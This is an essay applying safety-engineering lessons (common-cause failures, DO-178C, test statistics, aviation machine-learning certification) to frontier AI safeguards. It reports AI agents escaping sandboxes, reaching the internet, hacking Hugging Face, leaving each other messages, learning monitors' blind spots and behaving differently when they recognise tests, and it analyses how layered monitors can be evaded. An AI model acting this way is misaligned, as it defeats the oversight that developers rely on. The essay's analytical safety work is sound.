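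The standard requires that each part be able to meet the safety requirement alone and that the manufacturer look for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply. Two copies of one program don't count as independent because they contain the same mistakes. The numerical target for random hardware faults still applies to the whole system.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

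Suppose a system has two channels, each of which fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. These shared failures alone have a probability of:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

The system is now about 100 times more likely to fail, even though 99% of the failures are still independent. A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled that one too:

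| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 1% of failures hit every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁶ |

Engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause the beta factor, and for similar pieces of hardware they often assume it is between 1% and 10%. It is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Once a system has two decent channels, looking for shared causes is likely to improve it more than adding a third channel.

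### United Airlines Flight 232

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and it could fly after losing any one of them. It had no manual backup, because the surfaces were too heavy for pilots to move unaided. On 19 July 1989, a large spinning disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst, and the debris disabled all three systems. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, and 111 of the 296 people on board died. Investigators later found in simulator tests that a safe landing had been practically impossible.

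The systems were functionally separate, but their pipes ran close together in the cramped tail. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, this "compromised their independence". Regulators had foreseen the danger and in 1970 required the DC-10's design to limit the damage from a burst engine, but there was no formal guidance yet on how to do that. A similar failure had happened recently, in 1985, when a Japan Airlines 747 crashed after a rupture in its tail drained all four of its hydraulic systems.

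Each safeguard against a burst disk had also seemed good enough partly because people were counting on another. By the 1970s the industry knew that its older method of making titanium left too many defects, but it kept the older disks in service because it trusted inspections to find any cracks. Mechanics inspected this disk six times. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, they missed a crack that was probably about half an inch long.

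### Programs written apart can fail together

A spare copy of a program does not protect against mistakes in the program. In the 1970s some engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same requirements, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson cite advocates' suggestions that developers could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists, and that they could test two versions by checking whether the outputs agreed, without working out the right answer.

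Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. (Leveson later developed STPA.) They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

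Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many inputs as there would be if the programs failed independently. In the worst cases, eight failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

Voting would still have helped. The experiment's failure counts imply that, in a random group of three programs, the majority would have been wrong about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong roughly 600 times less often.

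The programmers were students working on one small problem, so these ratios don't carry over to other software. The likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places, and this is probably true of other software too. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were very similar.

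Language models have revived interest in the idea by making it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Versions written by one model are probably less independent than the students' programs, because they all come from the same training. Using models from different companies may not help much either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

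### Which AI safeguards share a cause

According to Tom's Hardware, David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, argued that AI labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear plants or aviation. A frontier developer can still list at least five kinds of safeguard, but the DC-10 shows that the number means little unless we know what the safeguards have in common.

| Safeguard | What it does | How it could fail together with another |
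|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model less inclined to do harm | The staff who choose the training examples also design the filters, and overlook the same danger in both |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Wording that misleads the model also misleads a filter built from a similar model |
| Monitoring | Looks for signs of harmful behaviour | A monitor built from the model it watches has the same blind spots |
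| Isolation | Limits what the model can reach | One administrator's account controls both the sandbox and the monitoring |
| Shutdown | Stops the model | The monitor misses the problem, so nobody gives the command |

A monitor built from the model it watches is the clearest example of redundancy with a shared cause of failure. It is attractive because it understands the work as well as the model does, while an older or simpler monitor might not. But if training has left the model unable to recognise some action as harmful, the monitor may well approve it. A fixed rule that blocks all network traffic is much cruder but doesn't share that flaw.

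OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that all three can keep pace with growing capabilities. That may be the only practical way to keep up, but a flaw in how the company trains its models could then weaken all three safeguards.

Extra stages of checking don't always provide redundancy. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a system in which small programs called classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Checking internal activity is a useful alternative to reading what the model writes. But the second stage mainly reduces false alarms. It can't catch anything the classifiers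 don't pass on, so the chances of a miss at each stage roughly add up instead of multiplying.

### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was training a research model on a search task that should have been offline. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

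According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that "the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did gain access, but monitoring detected it. This was an improvement on July, when isolation and monitoring both failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems did not alert the researchers running the July test, and that the company found out about the Hugging Face break-in a week later.

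Still, three safeguards failed in September. Training did not make the agent respect its limits, isolation did not contain it, and the automatic stop did not work. The escape came about a month after OpenAI announced tighter controls, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that those controls were insufficient.

The failed stop resembles the hidden lock fault in the FAA's thrust-reverser example, and the usual remedy for both is regular testing. Stan reports that California's governor had called for such tests two days before the incident, in an order that also asks officials to pursue a kill switch for frontier models.

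A fail-safe design would go further by making stopping the default. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A training run could need a fresh signal from the monitoring system every few minutes to continue. If the monitor or the connection broke, the run would stop. A capable agent might try to forge the signal, and false alarms would interrupt expensive work, but an unnoticed fault would no longer leave the developer without a way to stop the run. Customers can also overestimate their protection. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, notes that setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping.

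OpenAI paused training to make repairs, including blocking network access at two layers. If staff set up both layers from the same list of approved addresses, a mistake in the list would open both. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, but the company said it had found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This was a good exercise because it tested whether isolation and monitoring could fail together. The word "trivially" means the company's statement doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort.

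In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had already found a weakness of this kind. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

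### An agent that searches for gaps

When engineers calculate how much safety redundancy adds, they assume that parts fail by chance and that they know roughly how often. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers in such fields decide where a machine needs redundancy based on a detailed understanding of how it works and how its components fail. An AI agent's failures, unlike a hydraulic pipe's, may not be random, because the agent may look for the weakest point in its sandbox.

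This can make multiplication badly misleading even if the safeguards have no shared flaw. Suppose two safeguards each let through one attempt in 10,000. If an agent has to get past both in the same attempt, it needs about 100 million attempts on average. But if it doesn't have to pass the first safeguard again once it has succeeded, it needs about 10,000 attempts for each, or 20,000 in total, which is 5,000 times fewer. An agent that learns from its failures would need fewer still.

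There is some evidence that agents can do this. OpenAI has written that a model working over long periods "can learn the blind spots of an approval system", as quoted in the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift. A statement quoted by CyberScoop describes agents that share discoveries and combine weaknesses into routes that someone assessing each weakness separately might miss. Before the July break-in, OpenAI's models had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

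Security engineers have always faced opponents who search for gaps, so they usually assume that a determined attacker will get past any one layer, rather than multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. They ask whether anyone will notice and respond before the attacker gets through the rest. Some American safes, for example, are rated TL-30. Expert testers with tools failed to open the door in 30 minutes of work, so the safe is useful if guards arrive within that time.

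On this view, the two and a half hours from alert to shutdown on 20 September matter more than the number of layers. That is a long time for software that can send many requests a minute, and OpenAI says that safeguards should "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A developer can also make it harder for agents to keep the progress they make, by wiping the sandbox after each attempt, replacing passwords often and preventing agents from leaving messages for each other. In the example above, these measures move the number of attempts back towards 100 million.

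I think the reply largely succeeds as a way to design safeguards, but it doesn't rescue the calculation.

This kind of test depends on the testers' skill, and a new model may be better at finding gaps than the people and models that tested the defences. Multiplying failure probabilities still works for faults that occur by chance, such as two logging servers crashing on the same day.

### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

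The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. He wrote about systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and in which a fault spreads before anyone can intervene, a property he called tight coupling. He thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, even if everyone did their job well. A new safeguard adds parts that can interact with the others, may hide small failures, and can tempt managers to run the system harder. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

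A version of this problem makes it hard to shut down a model that runs on many machines. Stan reports that companies build data centres to avoid any single point of failure. The redundancy that protects the service therefore also makes it harder for a safeguard to shut the model down.

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, came to a more hopeful view by studying organisations that ran dangerous operations with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can call it off if they see a problem. Crews train constantly, and in an emergency the person who knows most can take charge regardless of rank. Much of the redundancy comes from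 people, who can notice a problem that no designer foresaw.

This evidence is seriously limited because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it's hard to tell which habits made the difference. Unlike an AI developer, a navy also doesn't have to beat competitors to market. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted better. In one of his cases, the US Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to check on the station if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. A nuclear explosion there could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

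Perrow's argument applies most strongly to systems that can't be paused, but developers can usually pause a training run. Stopping a run costs money and delays the work but puts nobody in danger, so developers can loosen the coupling by accepting more interruptions. They can also copy the carriers' constant practice by staging escapes without warning and timing how long their staff and automatic systems take to stop them.

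## Specifications, testing and the limits of test evidence

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours also covers systems that depend on software, but nobody tests flight software for a billion hours. Under DO-178C, the flight software standard, developers instead supply evidence about how they did the work. They show that they knew what the program had to do, wrote code to do it, and checked every step in between.

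### From a requirement to a tested line of code

The software team starts with requirements from the engineers who designed the wider system. It turns these into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do, then into low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from, and then into code. Records link each item to the one above it and to its tests. A reviewer can find the code and tests for any requirement, or find out why any line of code is there.

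Suppose a program controls the lock on a thrust reverser. It might be required to release the lock only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheel sensors or the altimeter shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Testers write tests from this requirement rather than from the code, since a test based on the code could repeat the programmer's misunderstanding. They also try abnormal inputs, such as an impossible altitude.

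The team then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, every decision must also have come out both ways. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Four tests are enough for the reverser lock:

| Lever pulled | Wheels show ground | Altimeter shows ground | Correct result |
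|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Release |
| No | Yes | No | Stay locked |
| Yes | No | No | Stay locked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Release |

The top two tests would satisfy level B, because they produce both outcomes of the decision. But they would miss a program in which someone had reversed the altimeter's signal, which could let the lock open in flight. The third test catches this error. Trying every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions it would take 1,024, while the level A criterion can need as few as 11.

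If the tests leave some code unexercised, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Coverage analysis can't detect a missing requirement if the code for it is missing too.

The top two levels differ mainly in how much independent checking they require. Level A has 71 objectives and level B has 69, but someone other than the author must check 30 of them at level A and 18 at level B.

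DO-178C doesn't explain why all this should make software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the missing argument. They found that the standard covers correctness, meaning that the program meets its requirements. Correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has put everything necessary into those requirements. The software team has to send any requirement it adds back to the safety analysts. A team can implement bad requirements perfectly, which is roughly what happened with the 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

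Holloway and Graydon also found that for many objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting documents gave a reason. The committee that spent more than six years on the current edition broadly agreed on the objectives, but its members often disagreed about why those objectives were needed. This fits the claim that aviation relies on standards and discipline, though the discipline is based more on experience and consensus than on a tested theory of which steps prevent accidents.

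### How much testing a low failure rate needs

A simple rule shows why testing can't replace this work. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below:

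3 ÷ n

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would turn up less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to an aircraft system, a self-driving car and an AI agent:

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
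| No more deaths than with human drivers, at 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | About 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| Misbehaviour in less than one in a million agent runs | 3 million runs | 125 days for 1,000 copies, if each run takes an hour |

The car figures come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016). They are minimums because they apply only if nobody dies during the test. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it's below a limit, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

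In the early 1990s, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that flight software is as reliable as it needs to be. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

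Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by predicting a program's reliability from how quickly it improved as they removed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Writing several versions of a program separately doesn't help either, because testers would still have to show that the versions rarely fail together. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a tester could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. The tester might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim a far lower failure rate than the real one.

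Butler and Finelli concluded that the industry had to accept a less demanding target or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Aviation chose the second option and kept its target. Littlewood similarly finds, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's own equations allow for such measurement when a system acts rarely and each test is quick. A program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

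An AI developer's automatic stop may be a system of this kind. Staff would need to run 3,000 tests without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At ten seconds each, the tests would take a little over eight hours, but they would have to include the conditions of a real emergency, such as an overloaded network or an agent that keeps starting new copies of itself.

The rule also ignores what people already know about a system before testing it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, made this objection to the RAND calculation. Nobody builds a car without many precautions, the contributor argued, so test miles add to existing confidence, but the calculation is still useful as a check on excessive claims. DO-178C can be seen as a way to earn that earlier confidence. A frontier developer can't review a model's weights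 the way engineers review code under DO-178C, so it depends more on tests.

### What an AI evaluation can measure

Three million runs is within reach for a company with thousands of chips, but it is well beyond the evidence that developers have published so far. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), it found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which misconfigured networks let Claude models reach the public internet and attack real targets. That is about one run in 23,500. Even if every run had been clean, the rule would have supported a limit of only one in 47,000. Many of the clean runs may also have shown little about the models' behaviour, because a model can't leave a sandbox that has no gap.

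Tests are much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. That rate is 15,000 times the one-in-a-million limit, and a few hundred runs would be enough to reveal the problem.

The figure is hard to interpret further because Asianet Newsable doesn't give the test conditions. Its precision depends on the number of runs. Three attempts in 200 runs would be compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 4.3%, while 150 in 10,000 would narrow the range to about 1.3% to 1.8%. If the testers gave the model a task it could complete only by leaving the sandbox, the rate in ordinary work may be far lower. An attempt might mean anything from checking whether a web address responds to exploiting a flaw in the sandbox software, and it may not have succeeded.

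Results for an earlier model show how much test conditions can matter. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. VentureBeat reports that one such attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A customer who saw only the coding result would not have known this.

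The same data show why it's risky to apply the 3/n rule to the 200 failed attempts. If every attempt on the screen-based system had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th attempt, but only 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. Attacks apparently succeed quickly on some set-ups and fail on others however often they are repeated. Repeated attempts on one set-up therefore partly repeat the same trial, so a developer needs to test many different situations as well as do many runs.

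### A model that recognises the test

Test results are evidence about ordinary use only if the tests resemble it. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) states that a self-driving car's test miles must include the same mix of conditions that human drivers meet. AI developers can try to make their tests resemble ordinary use by giving a model realistic tasks. But if the model can tell a test from real work, and behaves differently when it does, the results will be misleading even when the tasks are very realistic.

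In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more good results. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and Europe later made road measurements part of its approval tests.

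Volkswagen's engineers installed their software deliberately, but a language model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it. It may recognise tests because its training text includes descriptions of AI evaluations and because test scenarios often look artificial, such as a folder containing nothing but a password. If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 30,000 of three million clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit they support would be one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, the clean runs support no limit.

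Anthropic has tried to measure this effect by suppressing activity inside Claude Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result: a modest increase in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic accepted that the model might therefore assist with misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. It also offered a more reassuring explanation, that asking "is this a test?" might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi thought this should be fairly easy to check. He also noted that the intervention reduced the model's mentions of tests more than its recognition of them, so the true effect could be larger.

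The method is still promising because it gives AI developers an option that aircraft engineers neither have nor need, since an aircraft part can't know it is being tested. Developers can also monitor the model during real work, as the emissions researchers did with cars, though a failure at that stage can cause harm. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, and the statistics support him on this point.

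### Would more verification help?

Jensen Huang urged AI labs to do more checking, telling Ezra Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability, Dina reports. He expects the labs' balance to reverse and the computing power they use for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold. These are Huang's own estimates. He is better placed to judge how Nvidia divides its effort than how the labs do, and he has a commercial interest because a tenfold increase in evaluation would increase Nvidia's chip sales.

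The comparison is plausible for chips, because a company can't patch a flaw in silicon after manufacture and its engineers therefore spend a long time checking the design against its specification. But for an AI model, ten times as many clean test runs would, at best, lower the upper limit on the estimated failure rate by a factor of ten, and they wouldn't help if the model recognised that it was being tested. Chip verification also depends on having a specification, so an AI lab that wanted to copy Nvidia would first have to decide what to verify its model against.

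### Can anyone write the specification?

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised people worried about AI catastrophe for rejecting other fields' safety practices, calling this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such smart people had made. In 2022 he argued that AI developers should write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out particular behaviours and acceptable error rates for each use.

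Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes is a physicist who spent about six years at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

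According to Byrnes, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will meet. They also have a detailed model of how it works, which predicts that it will succeed. Their tests produce measurements to compare with that model, not just a pass or a fail, so a mismatch can reveal something they overlooked. His colleagues could not test their instrument in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but they understood it well enough that it worked there the first time.

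He then imagines an AGI that starts and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do on a given day ten years later, because cloud computing, one of the businesses he would build, didn't exist. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew, so nobody could write a complete specification of its behaviour.

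Byrnes argues that a list of things the AGI must not do, such as breaking the law, is not a sufficient specification, because a capable AGI that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. An AGI that follows the spirit of the list would, he says, do as well with the single instruction not to do bad things. In both cases the difficulty is making the AGI comply reliably, and a longer list doesn't solve that.

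I think he is right about compliance but too dismissive of the document. Well-meaning people disagree about whether an AI model should give a teenager medical advice or help a security researcher test an attack. A detailed specification can settle such cases, which "Don't do bad things" leaves open.

Byrnes still thinks AGI will need engineering practices more than a space probe does, because such systems have to make good decisions the first time they have the chance to seize power. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time for this work, a criticism that applies to Achiam's employer as well as its competitors.

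One reader objected that Byrnes had set too high a standard, since developers could aim for a 99.99% success rate on much narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be extremely reliable there and still fail in cold rain. To predict what happens in new conditions, engineers need to understand why the system works, and nobody understands a frontier model that well.

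### Behaviour specifications and flight software requirements

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, both similar to the document Achiam pictured. Both combine a few firm prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons of mass destruction, with a lot of guidance that calls for judgement. A commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that writing such specifications is already a large part of safety work on current models, and that the specifications get longer as the models improve.

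Model specifications differ from DO-178C requirements in ways that matter for testing. Reviewers of flight software have to confirm that each requirement is unambiguous and, from level C upwards, verifiable. A test can show whether the reverser lock stays shut, but two careful reviewers can read the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether it was honest enough. If the reverser test fails, engineers can trace the fault to particular lines of code and change them. A developer whose model departs from its specification usually has to train it further, which may alter behaviour that was fine before.

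Anthropic measures how well its models follow the constitution. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, both on this and on resisting misuse. But Sonnet 5 was slightly worse in a few respects, including its resistance to harmful instructions from the business deploying it. A better average is useful, but it doesn't show where the remaining failures are or whether they include the ones that would do the most damage.

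Holloway and Graydon warned that DO-178C alone would not be enough in industries where software developers write their own requirements, because its case for safety depends on someone else having analysed the hazards. Frontier developers write their own behaviour specifications, which may also lack an independent hazard analysis. They could partly fix this without any scientific advance by having a separate team derive some of the specification from a hazard analysis and review every later change.

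DO-178C's methods fit the ordinary software around a model much better than the model itself. "The sandbox passes network requests only to addresses on this list" is a requirement that engineers can trace to code, test with deliberately awkward inputs and give to an independent reviewer. Anthropic's models reached the internet through gaps in network settings of this kind, and OpenAI's agent found another such gap on 20 September. A developer could apply level A discipline to this software now. But that would protect people only while the agent works inside the sandbox, and the company founder that Byrnes imagines would have to work outside it.

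## How aircraft and car makers approve machine learning

Aircraft and car makers want to use learned components, mostly for tasks that are hard to write as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image or recognising a cyclist at night. They have kept their existing standards for the ordinary parts around these components and are writing new ones for the components. Aviation regulators still keep machine learning out of the most critical functions. Some cars already use it to drive with nobody at the wheel, but only in places the operator has chosen.

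### Why the old standards don't fit

An engineer can require a landing system to find the runway from three kilometres away in daylight. Under DO-178C, the engineer would then break this down into requirements detailed enough to code from, but nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels make a runway. A neural network learns its own rule during training. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the only low-level requirements are then the network itself, possibly thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, which the designer can't trace back to the original requirement.

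Coverage measurements also stop being useful for neural networks. In the reverser lock program, code that no test had reached was a sign of a missing test. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics companies that want these systems approved, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Analysts also have trouble listing the ways a network can fail, because some of its odd behaviours may be impossible to identify, as the FAA accepts.

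### Evidence about data and training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill this gap with "learning assurance". The term means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and works on inputs that were not in its training data.

In rough outline, engineers working on the runway network would first define the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system may run, such as daylight approaches to paved runways in light rain or better. They would collect and label images covering all of those conditions and set some aside for testing. After training the network on the rest, they would freeze it and test it on the reserved images, including some with added glare or noise. Then they would move it to the aircraft's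 own computer, which may round numbers differently from the training machines, and check that it still behaves the same way.

The domain now specifies much of what written requirements used to specify, and it isn't easy to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this as a remaining challenge, because EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a flight into a domain for one network. If a team forgot to include snow in the domain, it would collect no images of snow, and its network could still pass every test.

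Even good test results can fall far short of what aviation needs. Suppose the network misses the runway in 1% of 10,000 test images. The true rate on similar images is then very likely between 0.8% and 1.2%. But a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the network would be wrong about 360 times an hour, while aviation allows a major failure only once in 100,000 hours. Designers can close some of the gap by comparing successive images and using other sensors. However, errors tend to occur in successive images, because glare that spoils one picture is usually still there in the next.

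If a network is very small, researchers can sometimes prove how it behaves across a whole range of inputs instead of testing only a sample. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford studied 45 experimental networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advised drones how to avoid other aircraft. The team proved that some of the networks never gave certain kinds of wrong advice within a stated range of inputs, and found inputs that made others give such advice. A frontier model has many millions of times more weights than these networks, and people can type anything into it.

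### What aviation regulators allow

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system helps a person, who makes the decision and carries it out. At Level 2 it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or isn't involved. EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0, for background analysis unconnected to decisions. An AI agent that works for hours while an engineer waits for alerts would fall somewhere in Level 3.

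This scale is separate from the assurance level, which still depends on what a failure would do. For now, EASA will not accept items at level A or B for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and will accept only level D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024; guidance for individual projects | Levels 1 and 2; supervised learning up to level C, unsupervised at level D |
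| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026; comments were due by 12 August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) |
| EASA rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025; EASA has yet to respond to comments | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 |
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024; a plan, not a rule | Case-by-case approval, starting with less critical functions |
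| ARP6983/ED-324, a joint industry standard | Draft; publication due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning up to level C, with no learning in service |

EASA's proposal is its first step from guidance to regulation, and it also responds to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first proposal as technical guidance in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA says it is already using its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are rules it writes for one design.

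With conventional equipment, an aircraft designer can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up, much as car makers split an ASIL. EASA currently does not allow this inside a machine learning component. Where engineers can't fully explain a network, EASA expects extra safeguards, but these don't replace the assurance work. By the same standard, an AI developer could not use a good sandbox to make up for a poorly understood model.

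The FAA has written less and relied more on trial projects. Its existing rules require that a system do its job and that its failures be tolerable. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for a network that no longer changes, but it lacks a method for showing compliance. It wants to gain experience where a mistake would do little harm. It says level D might be enough for a small drone, even if a failure made the drone lose control, because a small drone endangers far fewer people than an airliner. In one early project, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was level D because the pilot could ignore the suggestions. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's domain, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules.

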